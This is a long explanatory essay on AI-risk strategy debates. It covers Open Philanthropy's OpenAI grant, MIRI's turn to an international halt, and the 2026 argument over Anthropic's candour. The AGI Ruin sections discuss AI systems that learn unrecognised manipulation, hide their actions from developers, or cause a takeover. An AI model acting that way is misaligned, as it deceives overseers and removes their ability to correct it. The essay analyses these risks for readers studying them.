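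Wei Dai, who writes about AI alignment, compared the process behind the OpenAI grant with the 2016 review of MIRI. All four advisers in the MIRI review had a background in machine learning or favoured an approach based on it, so they were likely to doubt MIRI's methods. Dai saw no sign that anyone with the opposite leaning, such as a researcher on highly reliable agent design, had examined the OpenAI grant in the same way. He thought this did not look good for an organisation trying to avoid blind spots.

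One respondent, speaking personally, was critical of deep learning but still thought the grant was a good idea. This person could think of nobody outside MIRI who knew its work better than Christiano, who had started with MIRI's approach before moving towards machine learning. Dai replied with a list of other contributors to the Agent Foundations Forum, a site for research like MIRI's. The respondent did agree that the published explanation did not reflect well on Open Philanthropy and that outsiders were right to ask for a better one.

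Open Philanthropy reported talking to other safety organisations and AI laboratories before making its decision, but did not say what they had advised. The personal ties do not show that the grant was a mistake, and people who know a laboratory well are often best able to judge it. However, Open Philanthropy acknowledged that its published reasoning was incomplete, so readers had to trust the judgement of staff whose closest advisers on AI worked for the grantee.

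Ben Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, also objected to the deal, whether or not the money mattered to OpenAI. He noted that $30 million was only about 3 per cent of the $1 billion that OpenAI expected to have, which had led some people to call the seat cheap. Hoffman argued that if the money meant little to OpenAI, then OpenAI must be getting something else, and the obvious candidate was Open Philanthropy's public support. If the money meant a lot, Open Philanthropy was helping to expand an organisation whose mission, in his opinion, increased the danger from AI.

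Several readers objected that Hoffman was treating everything as a matter of status. One pointed out that OpenAI already had famous founders and was hiring whomever it wanted, and asked for evidence that it needed anyone's endorsement. Another noted that donors had pledged the $1 billion but had not necessarily paid it, so $30 million might be a large share of the cash available. Hoffman worried less about people who already understood the field than about donors who, a year or so later, would see OpenAI among Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants, hear no criticism from the other grantees, and assume that everybody agreed.

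The comparison with MIRI made this worse. Aceso Under Glass, one of Hoffman's critics, sympathised with people who had worried about AI when doing so made them look strange. Now that the subject was becoming respectable, the money was going to more socially acceptable people who had dismissed it three years earlier. The commenter thought this was painful but had almost nothing to do with whether the newcomers would do a better job.

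### What Open Philanthropy got for its money

Outsiders know little about how Karnofsky used his position. When Elon Musk left the board in February 2018, OpenAI listed Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever, Sam Altman and Karnofsky as the four remaining directors. One vote in four was substantial for a funder that supplied a few per cent of the expected money, but the other three directors could outvote Karnofsky.

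An insider who later discussed the episode with Karnofsky said that Karnofsky had kept safety and governance on the agenda and encouraged the other leaders to spend time on them, but that it is hard to show what any single director has changed. Another person recalled Ajeya Cotra saying that the board seat had led to improvements and that she did not think the grant was a bad decision in retrospect, but that a confidentiality agreement prevented her from giving details. This recollection is second-hand and cannot be checked. Board members are ordinarily bound by confidentiality, so a funder that makes a grant in exchange for a board seat may never be able to show the public what the seat achieved.

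The possible harm is also hard to measure. The insider saw effectively no chance that OpenAI would not have started without the grant. It would more probably have run short of money sooner and created its for-profit company before 2019, or its other donors would have given more. On this view, the grant may even have slowed OpenAI down a little.

A critic answered that few people imagined OpenAI disappearing, and that they were comparing the existing OpenAI with one that had less money or had to accept worse terms from investors. To show how money might matter, another commenter treated research as a series of attempts that each cost $1 million and have a 1 per cent chance of producing an extremely impressive model. With these invented numbers, $30 million gives a laboratory with no other funds a 26 per cent chance of at least one success. The same $30 million raises the chance from 63 to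 73 per cent for a laboratory that already has $100 million, and adds practically nothing for one with $1 billion.

The insider thought OpenAI was much closer to the last case, because its founding donors had promised up to $1 billion. The insider had also served on the board of Vicarious and had seen investors fund a pure research company based on a good story and some modest milestones.

If that is right, it mostly resolves Hoffman's worry about expanding OpenAI, but not his question about what OpenAI wanted in return. The insider said that new organisations routinely give board seats to major early backers, and that Altman's invitation was friendly and he would not have minded a refusal. That makes it less likely that OpenAI was deliberately seeking legitimacy, though the grant could still have provided it. Karnofsky has since said that, other things being equal, faster AI progress is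 bad because it leaves less time to prepare.

*Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects*, an essay on LessWrong, applies a much stricter standard to the boards of AI projects. Under this standard, a project is adequate only if every member of its governing board fully understands how difficult and dangerous alignment is. A project that falls short can improve by signing a contract that gives control of its technology to a research group that does understand. The essay's example is OpenAI's early board. In December 2015 Musk apparently wanted to release the code of superhumanly capable AI, and if he could win over a majority of the directors, OpenAI would not meet the standard "even to a token degree". By this test a single sympathetic director achieves very little, because the other directors could outvote him on the decision that matters.

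### What Yudkowsky wanted from companies in 2021

In September 2021 Yudkowsky took questions from invited guests, nearly all of them anonymous, in an online chat. MIRI published a partly redacted transcript that November. He was very pessimistic, but his main complaint about AI companies was that they published too much.

Yudkowsky thought of the time left before AGI as a common resource that researchers use up when they publish, in return for status and higher salaries. An internal result that nobody hears about uses up very little. Announcing it uses up more, and so does each further step of publishing the method, releasing the code and releasing the trained model. He did not expect people to act against their own interests for long, so he wanted companies to let researchers keep discoveries secret, even from most of their colleagues, without losing promotions or pay.

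He would have been "super interested" in working with DeepMind researchers on those terms. He said he might also have worked at Anthropic if it had let him and five particular people run a project closed off from everyone else, though he doubted it had the time or interest. He was more wary of OpenAI because he considered openness close to the worst possible strategy, but said he would reconsider if it changed its name to "ClosedAI" and fired everybody who believed in the original mission. He advised people who preferred not to destroy the world to consider joining Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, or whoever else was in the lead and seemed to feel the same way.

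In 2021 Yudkowsky agreed with Open Philanthropy at least that the leading companies mattered and that some of their leaders might listen, but he did not think this would be enough. He expected DeepMind to reach AGI first and somebody else to follow within about a year. If that was Anthropic, he could imagine it also holding back. After another two years, he expected the technology to spread to Facebook's AI laboratory, to hobbyists and to intelligence agencies stealing code from each other, and he could not see how the world would survive that.

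A guest asked whether it would help to make the public afraid of AI research. Yudkowsky suggested that it might delay the research by three months, or perhaps two years, but would lose a great deal of goodwill. Another guest thought public hostility had delayed the genetic modification of humans by more than three months. Yudkowsky replied that the public had rejected good uses along with bad ones and driven the research to other countries. He expected officials to respond to fear of AI by deciding that their own government had to build it first. He had written fiction about a civilisation that stopped all progress in computing, but he said of a worldwide halt that "Earth was never going to go down that route".

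### Planning for likely failure

On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky published a post announcing that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity", though MIRI had no such strategy. He and Soares endorsed a clarification that the title and one of the post's answers were April Fools' jokes, but that Yudkowsky's despair was real. Not all his colleagues were as gloomy. In a survey the year before, five MIRI researchers gave estimates of the chance of failure ranging from 66 to 98 per cent.

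The post recommends judging an action by how much it improves the logarithm of humanity's odds of survival. On this scale, doubling the odds counts the same however small they are, so raising the chance of survival from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent is worth about as much as raising it from 10 to 18 per cent. People can do useful work by this measure without believing that they will probably win. Yudkowsky hoped it would keep them from adopting comfortable assumptions just to make their plans look workable, and from telling strategic falsehoods.

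*Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, a reply on LessWrong, accepts for the sake of argument that humanity is probably doomed and that people should maximise the log odds of survival. It objects to Yudkowsky's "death with dignity" slogan as depressing and likely to make people work less well. Other readers reported the opposite effect, and one said the post had helped persuade them to start working on alignment. This disagreement was about motivation, but Yudkowsky's advice is also relevant to working at AI companies, because he wanted people to notice how many hopeful assumptions a plan needed. Someone who takes a safety job because a careful company might win the race is making at least two, that the company will stay careful and that it will then know how to align what it builds.

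### Why one careful company would not be enough

Yudkowsky gave his reasons in June 2022 in *AGI Ruin*, a list of 43 points. He would accept a powerful AGI that could do the job he thought necessary with less than a 50 per cent chance of killing more than a billion people. He thought alignment was possible, and that people with a textbook from a hundred years in the future could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. Without the textbook, they would have to find the right methods by trial and error, and the first serious failure of a system capable of killing everyone would leave nobody alive to try again.

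Yudkowsky accepts that developers can learn from weaker systems, but doubts whether what they learn will still apply to stronger ones. In the 2021 discussion he imagined training a young AI to believe that 2 + 2 = 5 in certain contexts. A far more intelligent version would probably work out that the answer is 4, because its general grasp of arithmetic would override the exception. He thought training against manipulation could fail in the same way. Developers can penalise the manipulation they recognise, but as the system gets better at predicting people, it may discover kinds they do not recognise.

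One guest thought this unlikely because a system would need much deeper corrections than that to be useful for complex work, and attentive developers would probably see warning signs. Yudkowsky answered that a sufficiently intelligent system would also find it useful to hide what it was doing.

As one commenter under Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* understood them, Christiano and Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, disagree with him on this point. They expect that no project will get far ahead of the others and that systems that could destroy the world will not suddenly emerge from harmless ones. They also expect plenty of early evidence of misalignment and, if alignment is hard, a series of smaller disasters. Safety would then depend on keeping the better projects in the lead, catching other projects' failures early and spreading good practice. People inside the companies could do a lot of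 that work.

Yudkowsky did not believe that events would move slowly enough. *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* states that AI able to do science and engineering will probably outperform people by a wide margin as soon as somebody builds it, or very soon after. If so, there may be little time to learn from small disasters.

A company that solves its own safety problem still has competitors that may not. In *AGI Ruin* Yudkowsky estimated that two years after the leader becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. If each of the six independently has a 90 per cent chance of refraining, the chance that all six refrain is 0.9⁶, or about 53 per cent. If an excellent safety team makes one of them completely reliable, the figure rises only to about 59 per cent. This calculation assumes that one failure is fatal. If Christiano is right that stronger and better-behaved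 projects can contain a failure elsewhere, the calculation doesn't apply, and making the leader safer is worth far more.

Yudkowsky applied this reasoning to interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, which is among the most respected safety research. He imagined researchers discovering that a system at DeepMind was planning to kill people. DeepMind could refuse to run it, but this would not tell anyone how to build a safe system of the same power, and Facebook's laboratory might destroy the world two years later. He argued that a weak, harmless AI would not help either, comparing its safety to that of a sponge.

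He concluded that the first careful developer would have to use its AI for a "pivotal act" that would stop anybody else from building an unaligned AGI. His example was destroying all the world's GPUs, the chips used to train AI. He did not recommend this, and thought it would take slightly more power than was necessary. Any AI capable of a pivotal act would be dangerous, so the developer could not avoid the alignment problem by building a weaker one. Scott Alexander summarised the dilemma in Astral Codex Ten's *Practically-A-Book Review*, writing that even if good people are the first who can build AGI, they may either build the dangerous system themselves or waste their lead until someone worse does.

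*AGI Ruin* also criticises safety researchers and their funders. Yudkowsky wrote that most researchers chose problems on which they could appear to succeed, and that another billion dollars would produce "mostly noise". He thought funders could not tell good alignment work from bad without his help, which he did not have the stamina to give. He had slightly more hope for large prizes paid for good work already done. He also complained that most organisations had no plan for surviving AGI, and that few even realised they might look better with a pretend plan that could fool effective altruists too modest to trust their own judgement. Hoffman had worried in 2017 that a respected funder would make a risky company look safe, and Yudkowsky was describing how a pretend plan could do the same without any funding.

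His claim about funders is the hardest of these to assess, because if only one person can recognise good work, nobody else can check whether he is right about that. The arguments about competition are easier to assess, and they do not depend on his opinion of other researchers.

### The turn to an international halt

*AGI Ruin* mentions one other way to avoid the danger, which is a complete stop to progress in both hardware and software everywhere on Earth. Without that, even if all the powerful developers held back together, they would only delay the danger. Yudkowsky did not treat such a stop as a plan until March 2023, when he called in *TIME* magazine for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large new training runs, backed by an international agreement that governments would enforce.

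The proposed enforcement drew the most attention. A reader of *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, the EA Forum copy of the article, said Yudkowsky was calling for a particular military strike, then corrected this after a discussion. Yudkowsky wanted governments to adopt a clear policy under which they might attack a "rogue datacenter" that broke the agreement, but he was not asking them to attack anything at the time.

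MIRI (2024) said in a strategy statement by Malo Bourgon that its main objective was to get the major governments to agree to an international halt on progress towards AI smarter than humans until people understood such systems far better and could keep them away from reckless users. If governments were unwilling, MIRI wanted them to at least create an "off switch", meaning the legal powers and technical means to shut down a dangerous project or the whole field later. Bourgon thought these efforts were very unlikely to save humanity, but more likely to succeed than any other plan he knew of.

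MIRI did not want the halt to last forever, and would consider it an enormous tragedy if humanity never developed superintelligence. Soares had suggested that researchers could meanwhile try to enhance human intelligence or copy human brains into computers, which he thought much less dangerous. Yudkowsky agreed that smarter humans should be the ones to work on alignment.

MIRI gave two reasons for changing its mind. First, it had become even less hopeful that anyone would solve alignment in time. In an autumn 2023 poll, its researchers' median estimate was that AGI would arrive in nine years, although one said 52. Second, the public had reacted better than MIRI expected. Yudkowsky's article was the most visited page on *TIME*'s website for a week. The chief executives of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.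 At a US Senate forum that Bourgon attended, the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, opened by asking everyone for their probability of doom.

In 2021, Yudkowsky was wrong, or at least too pessimistic, about how sensibly people would respond to the argument. But he also predicted that frightened governments would race to build AGI themselves, and the fact that senators took notes at a meeting does not show that governments would choose a treaty instead. MIRI acknowledged that such an agreement would be difficult to reach and enforce.

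MIRI called the statement from the chief executives pivotal in making concern about the danger respectable. One of Open Philanthropy's arguments for getting close to OpenAI had been that leading companies could do this. It would be a stretch to credit the 2017 grant for the statement, but lobbying for a halt, MIRI's preferred route, became more plausible partly because company leaders spoke up. This suggests that persuading those leaders and lobbying for a halt need not always be rival strategies.

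### Objections to MIRI's new strategy

Some effective altruists welcomed the MIRI (2024) statement. One EA Forum reader commented under it that they had long hoped MIRI would do this. The reader argued that if nobody could speed up alignment research enough, somebody had to slow down the rest of AI research.

On LessWrong, the main objection was that MIRI had given up on the science too early. One commenter estimated that only 10 or 20 people had ever tried an original approach to alignment, and that many of them thought in similar ways. Late nineteenth-century physicists also thought alike. They spent decades looking for the ether because they all assumed absolute rest, and the field moved quickly once Einstein dropped that assumption. The commenter wanted more people working from different starting points, and worried that hopelessness and the move towards policy would discourage them.

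Another commenter worried about MIRI's credibility. If MIRI told everyone that alignment was extremely hard and companies then announced progress, most people would be unable to tell whether the progress was real and might stop listening to MIRI about anything. Someone defending MIRI replied that it also used other arguments, but that its leaders really did rely on this one and it was honest to include it. The defender admitted that they would be "much less gung-ho about government intervention" without the premise that nobody would solve alignment in time.

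That admission identifies the most important premise in MIRI's case. Someone who thinks the leading companies have a fair chance of aligning their systems has reason to help them, and to fear that a treaty would hold back the careful developers while others cheat. But if the chance is close to zero, enlarging a company's safety team achieves little. The two sides can therefore consider each other's spending wasteful even if they agree on how bad extinction would be.

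MIRI's staff were divided. Lisa Thiergart added a dissenting note to the 2024 statement, saying that over the next one to three years she expected more from influencing decision-makers in AI companies and building agreement among researchers than from hoping for substantial regulation. She wanted MIRI to keep doing research, and to focus more on presenting technical evidence to companies, regulators and governments' scientific advisers than on making philosophical arguments to the public. She also thought outside organisations should help write safety standards, so that companies would not be the only source of expertise. Her approach is much closer to the one behind the OpenAI grant, though it doesn't involve funding a company or joining its board.

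Yudkowsky and Soares presented the argument to general readers in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In the discussion under *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, a MIRI representative conceded that the institute's past was a poor guide to its next projects, because it planned to try things it had never done. The best evidence it could offer was the book, which had also been a new kind of project for MIRI and which it considered a success.

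## The April 2026 argument over candour and Anthropic

In April 2026, Bensinger was discussing effective altruism on X when somebody asked why he thought its effect on AI risk was only about 55 per cent likely to be positive. He answered in a comment, then republished the answer as a separate post without the context. Scott Alexander replied on X, and the argument spread to LessWrong, where Habryka and Shlegeris joined in. They disagreed about whether effective altruists had been open about the danger, and whether the world was better off with Anthropic, Amodei's company, where Karnofsky now worked.

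### Bensinger's charge

Bensinger complained that effective altruists had provided much of the early money and talent for two of the leading AI companies. He also thought they chose their words for effect instead of just reporting what they believed. Finally, he accused them of invoking "modest epistemology", the idea that people should distrust their own unusual conclusions and defer to wider opinion, whenever they wanted to dismiss an alarming view or win a public relations battle.

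He was thinking especially of "Dario and a cluster of Open-Phil-ish people", to whom he attributed three beliefs:

1. AI will soon be vastly superhuman, but a good scientist worries only about the risks that current data show.
2. Sceptics must prove that alignment cannot be solved, while supporters of an international agreement must prove that governments can cooperate.
3. People who worry about AI should play down their concerns, so that they have allies and influence when an important opportunity comes.

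Bensinger usually doubts that the people who sped up the AI race made much difference, because somebody else might have done the same. He thought this excuse was weaker for effective altruists. In his view, ordinary scientists are bad at political games and would probably have said what they feared. Engineers put the burden on the builder to prove that a bridge is safe, and the public usually wants frightening technologies banned. He therefore suspected that effective altruists had done more harm than whoever would have taken their place.

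### Alexander's reply

Alexander said the charge was false, and that attacking others who worried about AI was a bad strategy anyway. He had seen little lying or evasion among effective altruists, apart from Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX. Karnofsky had put the chance of doom at 50 per cent on his blog. He had also called the situation terrifying and said that if everyone thought as he did, "we would probably just pause AI development". Amodei had given a 25 per cent chance that things would go "really, really badly".

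Amodei had also said he wished there were five or ten more years before AGI, but he said geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology and an agreement with them would be very hard to enforce. He thought that if the United States stopped selling chips to China, the leading companies could settle the pace among themselves. Alexander basically agreed, though he would try negotiating with China and keep the chip policy as a backup.

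Alexander believed that no approach was likely to work, so people should try many at once. He supported MIRI's campaign for a halt as one of them. But he thought MIRI and some PauseAI activists were trying to sabotage the others. He felt "like a chump trying to cooperate while you're defecting", and worried that MIRI would use any help he gave it against other safety advocates.

He also rejected Bensinger's claim that governments are quick to ban things, saying he knew of no competent ban on anything as valuable and as far along as AI. Bensinger conceded that he had been too glib if readers took him to mean that a ban would be easy. He had wanted to persuade people who ruled out a ban that it was "hard but maybe doable".

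### How open is open enough?

Alexander and Bensinger were applying different standards. Alexander's quotations show that Karnofsky and Amodei had stated high risks in public. Bensinger replied that he had never denied this. He wanted to know what an uninformed person would learn from Anthropic's average statement, weighted by prominence. Amodei had given his 25 per cent estimate when an interviewer asked for a number. Anthropic had not put a warning on its front page or asked the public to write to Congress.

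Someone could test this by collecting a year of Anthropic's announcements and asking ordinary readers how dangerous they thought the company considered AI, but nobody in the argument did. Whatever the results, people would disagree about how much warning a company owes the public. Bensinger granted that Anthropic was more candid than OpenAI, but thought a company building something that endangers everyone should meet a far higher standard than its competitors do.

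The 25 per cent figure is also less clear than Alexander made it sound. Shlegeris believed Amodei sincerely put the risk of catastrophic misalignment below 5 per cent, an estimate Shlegeris considered very bad. Alexander largely accepted this, but thought Amodei saw a fairly high risk of something like permanent dictatorship. If they are right, most of the 25 per cent is about disasters other than an AI takeover, which a listener could not have known from the words "really, really badly". This supports Bensinger's complaint that outsiders learn very little from the phrase. It also weakens any suggestion that Amodei was hiding a belief like MIRI's, because he may sincerely think a takeover unlikely.

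Bensinger's better example came from Amodei's testimony to lawmakers. Amodei had said that the "abstract and distant nature of long-term risks" made them hard to approach through policy, and that it might be best to practise on more imminent ones. Bensinger argued that nobody who expected powerful AI as soon as Amodei did could justify calling its risks distant. Readers can check this without knowing anyone's private thoughts, by comparing the testimony with Amodei's forecasts at the time.

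He also cited Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, on Amodei's essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. Greenblatt thought the essay strongly implied that Anthropic could build powerful AI without unreasonable risk if it had a small lead over its competitors. Greenblatt did not believe this, and expected that many of Anthropic's safety staff did not either. Alexander had quoted a passage from the same essay in which Amodei says humanity needs to wake up.

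Bensinger went further in some of his other accusations, saying that Anthropic had lied to the public when it presented its safety policy as a binding commitment, and to investors when it said it would not speed up AI progress. The company's statements and later conduct are on record, but calling a broken promise a lie requires knowing what the company intended when it made the promise, and Bensinger did not show that.

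One commenter, who briefs European officials on AI, thought that both men were arguing about a secondary problem. Perhaps 2 per cent of the policymakers this person dealt with knew enough about the danger to have an opinion, another 10 per cent had heard something about it, mostly from people who dismissed it, and the remaining 88 per cent had never discussed it. These are one person's impressions, but if they are roughly right, having more people explain the danger would help more than better wording.

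### MIRI's part in starting the race

Alexander thought that anyone who attacked Open Philanthropy for its careful phrasing should first admit that MIRI was "directly responsible for all of our current problems". By his account, MIRI had introduced DeepMind to its funders, drawn Altman and Musk into AI, and spread excitement about superintelligence through Silicon Valley. It had told investors that AI would be enormously powerful and would then destroy the world, and they had focused more on the power than on the danger, which a more strategic MIRI might have foreseen.

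The story about DeepMind is well supported. Hagey reported in *How Peter Thiel’s Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution* (2025) that Yudkowsky inspired one of DeepMind's co-founders, helped connect the company with Thiel, and influenced Thiel's early AI investments. Yudkowsky at first favoured hastening the arrival of superhuman AI, and only later came to expect disaster from it.

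Bensinger called the larger claim, that MIRI had started the deep learning revolution, a myth that people repeat because it is funny. He did not think MIRI had brought AI closer on balance, and he thought any such effect was small. He said the fear of shortening timelines had constrained everything he wrote in his 13 years at MIRI. His view does not contradict Hagey's account, since DeepMind might have found other backers without Yudkowsky. Historians can establish who introduced whom, but how much the introductions changed the date of AGI depends on what the investors would have done without them.

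Others objected to how Alexander divided the blame. Shlegeris called the accusation "quite unfair". Habryka pointed out that Alexander had himself been writing about AI at nearly the same time. Another commenter doubted that MIRI had planned, or even endorsed, some of the events that drew attention to AI. This commenter also noted that people known for careful public relations were generating plenty of excitement in 2026, so early hype could hardly be blamed on a lack of strategy.

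Alexander's argument poses a real difficulty for Bensinger. If MIRI's warnings encouraged investors, then plain speech about powerful AI can make the danger worse, and people have a reason to consider how an audience will hear them. Bensinger's description of MIRI's caution shows that he partly accepts this. He complained that Anthropic took care in "exactly the wrong direction", enthusiastic about AI's power and hesitant about its hazards.

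### A world without Anthropic

Alexander imagined that if MIRI had had its way, nobody would have founded Anthropic and no safety-minded people would have joined the AI companies. The race would be between xAI, Meta and OpenAI, none of which would have a serious alignment team. The head of a leading company would not be begging policymakers to wake up, and the alignment researcher Jan Leike would not have substantial computing power for his work.

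He accepted that AI might have arrived a couple of years later in that world, but thought the delay would have been worthless. In his view, the time that matters is between people recognising the danger and the danger arriving, and AI progress causes both. If people recognise the danger in 2026 and it arrives in 2030, slower progress that moves both dates back by two years still leaves them four years to act.

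The argument depends on public awareness being delayed by the full two years. If books, films and draft treaties also raise awareness, and campaigners can produce them while the technology lags, awareness might be delayed by only one year, to 2027. People would then have five years before the danger arrived in 2032. MIRI's history partly supports Alexander, because MIRI found the public receptive only after ChatGPT appeared. But advocates also raised some of that awareness, so the two dates probably would not shift by exactly the same amount.

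Habryka objected along these lines. He estimated that more than 200 people who worried about AI had gone to work at Anthropic or engaged in internal politics at OpenAI. He thought the world would have been much better if they had instead prepared treaties, worked on negotiations between the United States and China, and explained the danger to every audience imaginable. Habryka had first thought Alexander meant that MIRI wanted only a short pause. When another reader corrected him, he admitted the mistake but said he disagreed just as strongly with the correct interpretation.

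Some people also doubt that another company would have taken Anthropic's place. An EA Forum commenter argued that without Anthropic, probably no company indifferent to alignment would have come close to competing with OpenAI. Anthropic's founders included people largely responsible for OpenAI's early success with GPT models, and Amazon would have had no comparable outside company to invest in. If the commenter is right, OpenAI would have had a stronger lead without Anthropic, and less money would have gone into the AI race. OpenAI might also have kept some of the staff who left, though nobody can say how much influence they would have had there.

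Bensinger had heard a similar argument before. When MIRI privately expressed doubts about OpenAI in its early days, people replied that it was crucial to support Altman and Musk because Hassabis was untrustworthy. He thought Open Philanthropy's circle was bad at distinguishing a company slightly better than its rivals from one good enough to succeed. OpenAI's history makes this a fair warning, although Anthropic could still be better than the company that would have taken its place.

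One of the benefits Alexander listed, which almost nobody else accepted, was Safe Superintelligence, the company run by Ilya Sutskever, formerly of OpenAI. Alexander described it as "sitting on $50 billion" for a secret alignment project. Habryka saw it as just another company trying to build superintelligence. Shlegeris asked why Alexander thought Sutskever was working on alignment at all. Alexander replied that Sutskever seemed frightened and had promised to release nothing until he was sure it was safe. A commenter who generally sided with Alexander was not convinced. As far as the commenter knew, the company had never published anything about how it planned to advance alignment or hired anyone known for thoughtful work on safety.

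Commenters also disagreed about whether safety work inside a company can backfire. One noted that many alignment researchers had worked on WebGPT, a precursor to ChatGPT, and took this as a sign that such researchers often end up making AI more capable. Another argued that solving obvious problems may lead a company to release a system that still has less obvious ones. A third replied that this could happen only if the company would otherwise have waited for a solution, and pointed out that companies had released models that users could still trick into helping with terrorism. The third commenter concluded that companies would not wait for a solution to less visible problems such as deceptive AI either, so solving those problems would be a clear gain.

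### Whose views did Bensinger describe?

Shlegeris thought both posts were badly confused. He complained that Bensinger had lumped together people with very different opinions. Shlegeris counted Karnofsky, Cotra, Carlsmith, Lukas Finnveden and Tom Davidson as Open Philanthropy's AI researchers, though none of them still worked there. He knew them and talked to them regularly, and guessed that Bensinger had spent less than 40 hours in his life discussing these matters with them.

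| Belief in Bensinger's post | Does it fit Anthropic's leaders? | Does it fit Open Philanthropy's former AI researchers? |
|---|---|---|
| Worry only about risks that current data show | Shlegeris: yes, in simplified form | Shlegeris: no. Habryka: closer to what Karnofsky and Cotra once said |
| Make critics prove alignment impossible, and treaty supporters prove cooperation possible | Shlegeris: a somewhat reasonable accusation | Shlegeris: no |
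| Play down concerns to gain influence | Shlegeris: not very | Shlegeris: he never felt such pressure. Habryka: closer to what Karnofsky and Cotra once said |

Shlegeris had good reason to deny that the researchers held the first belief. They had spent years writing about dangers from systems that did not yet exist, as Carlsmith's report shows. He had also taken part in many discussions about whether MIRI should have more influence. He thought the main argument against giving MIRI more influence was that it was wrong about the risk and bad at explaining itself. He did not object to MIRI saying openly that the risk was high.

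Habryka answered that Shlegeris was defending the wrong people. He found Bensinger's summary somewhat unfair but reasonably accurate for Anthropic's leaders, and he guessed that it also fitted Alexander Berger and the head of the Centre for Effective Altruism. These people held much of the authority in effective altruism, while almost nobody on Shlegeris's list had authority at Coefficient Giving. Habryka had come to think that staff one level below the leaders held more reasonable views, but that those views had surprisingly little effect on priorities. Yudkowsky had taken a similar position in December 2025, when he refused to count dissent from people who did not control money.

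Habryka also thought it made sense to group Anthropic with effective altruism. He had kept spreadsheets of people working on AI safety and estimated that Anthropic employed about 55 per cent of those in the movement, weighted by talent. Karnofsky had married one of the company's founders. Some commenters were sceptical of the estimate, and one pointed out that people in the San Francisco Bay Area often work together, or marry, without agreeing. A headcount could settle part of the disagreement, but weighting people by talent is largely subjective.

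One participant tried to check Habryka's claim that Cotra used to express something like the first and third beliefs. The participant remembered nothing of the kind, asked ChatGPT to search her writings, and reported that it had found nothing. Habryka thought the same answer showed some resemblance. When he put the beliefs in more neutral language, ChatGPT replied with a "qualified yes" to the first and a "strong yes" to the third. The exchange produced no clear quotation. One of the closest matches was Cotra's mention of a concern that a report that looked too slick might increase interest in building powerful AI, which is a different worry from looking alarmist. Habryka was only about 75 per cent confident that the statements he remembered existed in writing, and did not look for them.

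### Who was cooperating?

Bensinger asked how a critical post could sabotage Anthropic's work. Amodei had opened his essay by attacking a view that sounded like MIRI's, calling its pessimism about alignment self-fulfilling. Bensinger asked why Amodei's criticism of MIRI counted as cooperating when MIRI staff's criticism of Amodei counted as defecting. Alexander had suggested that Amodei needed to distance himself from MIRI to reach people MIRI had put off, but Shlegeris thought most of Amodei's audience had never heard of MIRI.

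A commenter who knew PauseAI's British branch well said that it spent essentially no time thinking about other safety advocates. The same person noted that Yudkowsky and Soares call interpretability researchers "heroes" in their book, though they do not expect the research to succeed in time. Shlegeris agreed that MIRI put very little effort into attacking its allies. Outsiders can partly check how an organisation spends its time, and this evidence counts against Alexander's talk of sabotage.

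Another commenter used a bargaining game to explain why both sides felt wronged. Two players each name a share of a pie, from 0 to 100 per cent. If the shares add up to 100 or less, each player gets what they named; otherwise, both get nothing. Any pair that adds up to exactly 100, such as 50–50 or 35–65, is stable, because neither player can gain by changing their number alone. The rules don't determine which split is fair, so each player can sincerely believe that the other is asking for too much.

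On this reading, Alexander's reluctance to help MIRI was a threat to destroy some of the pie, and so was Habryka's reaction to Alexander. Habryka had written that he was seriously considering leaving the field that day. He admitted that this was partly a threat, but said he was mainly exhausted from being told that he was imagining things whenever he described hostile behaviour. He was also angry that Open Philanthropy had cut off funding to people who spoke openly, which he attributed to Moskovitz's wish to control how they communicated. Other participants denied that Alexander was trying to deceive anyone, and one suggested that Alexander had "somewhat snapped" because PauseAI supporters and people close to MIRI had been so hostile on X.

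### What each side withdrew

Bensinger apologised to Shlegeris for sounding harsher than he intended. He had wanted to describe both the present views of Amodei and some other leading figures and the habits that earlier EA leaders might have spread. He admitted that mixing the two was "needlessly confusing and sloppy". The sarcastic criticisms in his summaries had made this worse. He accepted that many past and present staff of Open Philanthropy held very reasonable views, and he was unsure how to divide responsibility for the culture he disliked between them, Oxford and the rationalists.

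Shlegeris had corrected Bensinger for a similar mistake in an earlier conversation, when Bensinger thought a book reviewer was fairly content with how things were going. Shlegeris pointed out that the reviewer had called the risk of an AI takeover "enormously important", and Bensinger thanked him. Shlegeris thought people at MIRI often heard "this will probably be fine" as "this is guaranteed to be fine". That would explain how Bensinger could misdescribe people without meaning to.

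Bensinger withdrew only some of what he had said. He still called Open Philanthropy's bet on OpenAI a disaster, still believed that people in and around the organisation had contributed to a culture of soft-pedalling, and stood by his criticism of Anthropic.

Alexander took back his claim that MIRI had a strategy of undermining effective altruists. He had seen several of its communications staff attack them and assumed they spoke for the institute. Yudkowsky told him they did not, and Bensinger's LessWrong profile carries a similar notice. Alexander apologised and narrowed his complaint to PauseAI, Bensinger and "maybe sort of Eliezer". He still thought the behaviour of MIRI and PauseAI had given "doomers" a bad name. He also still saw Amodei as a possible ally whom the movement could turn into an enemy by attacking too soon.

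## Good Ventures' 2024 funding exclusions and Habryka's criticism

Habryka's anger at Moskovitz in April 2026 goes back to June 2024, when Good Ventures announced that it would stop funding several kinds of work, and Lightcone lost access to the foundation's money. Moskovitz answered critics on the EA Forum, and Habryka was the most persistent of them. The exchange is unusually informative because Moskovitz gave his reasons himself instead of leaving his advisers to explain them.

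### What Good Ventures announced

Berger shared the foundation's statement on the EA Forum on 14 June 2024, and the forum's *Good Ventures* entry lists 143 comments on his post. Good Ventures planned to stop funding "a handful of sub-causes" that made up less than 5 per cent of its annual grantmaking and less than 10 per cent of any one focus area. It would not close any programme entirely, and it expected its giving in existing areas to keep growing. By default, it would not enter new causes in the near term.

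The foundation said it had expanded quickly and taken on too much. Each new cause demanded time and energy from its leaders that it had not planned for. It now wanted fewer strategies, ones its leaders believed in and had time to engage with. It said the decision did not reflect the value of the grantees' work and admitted it was very likely passing up significant opportunities to do good.

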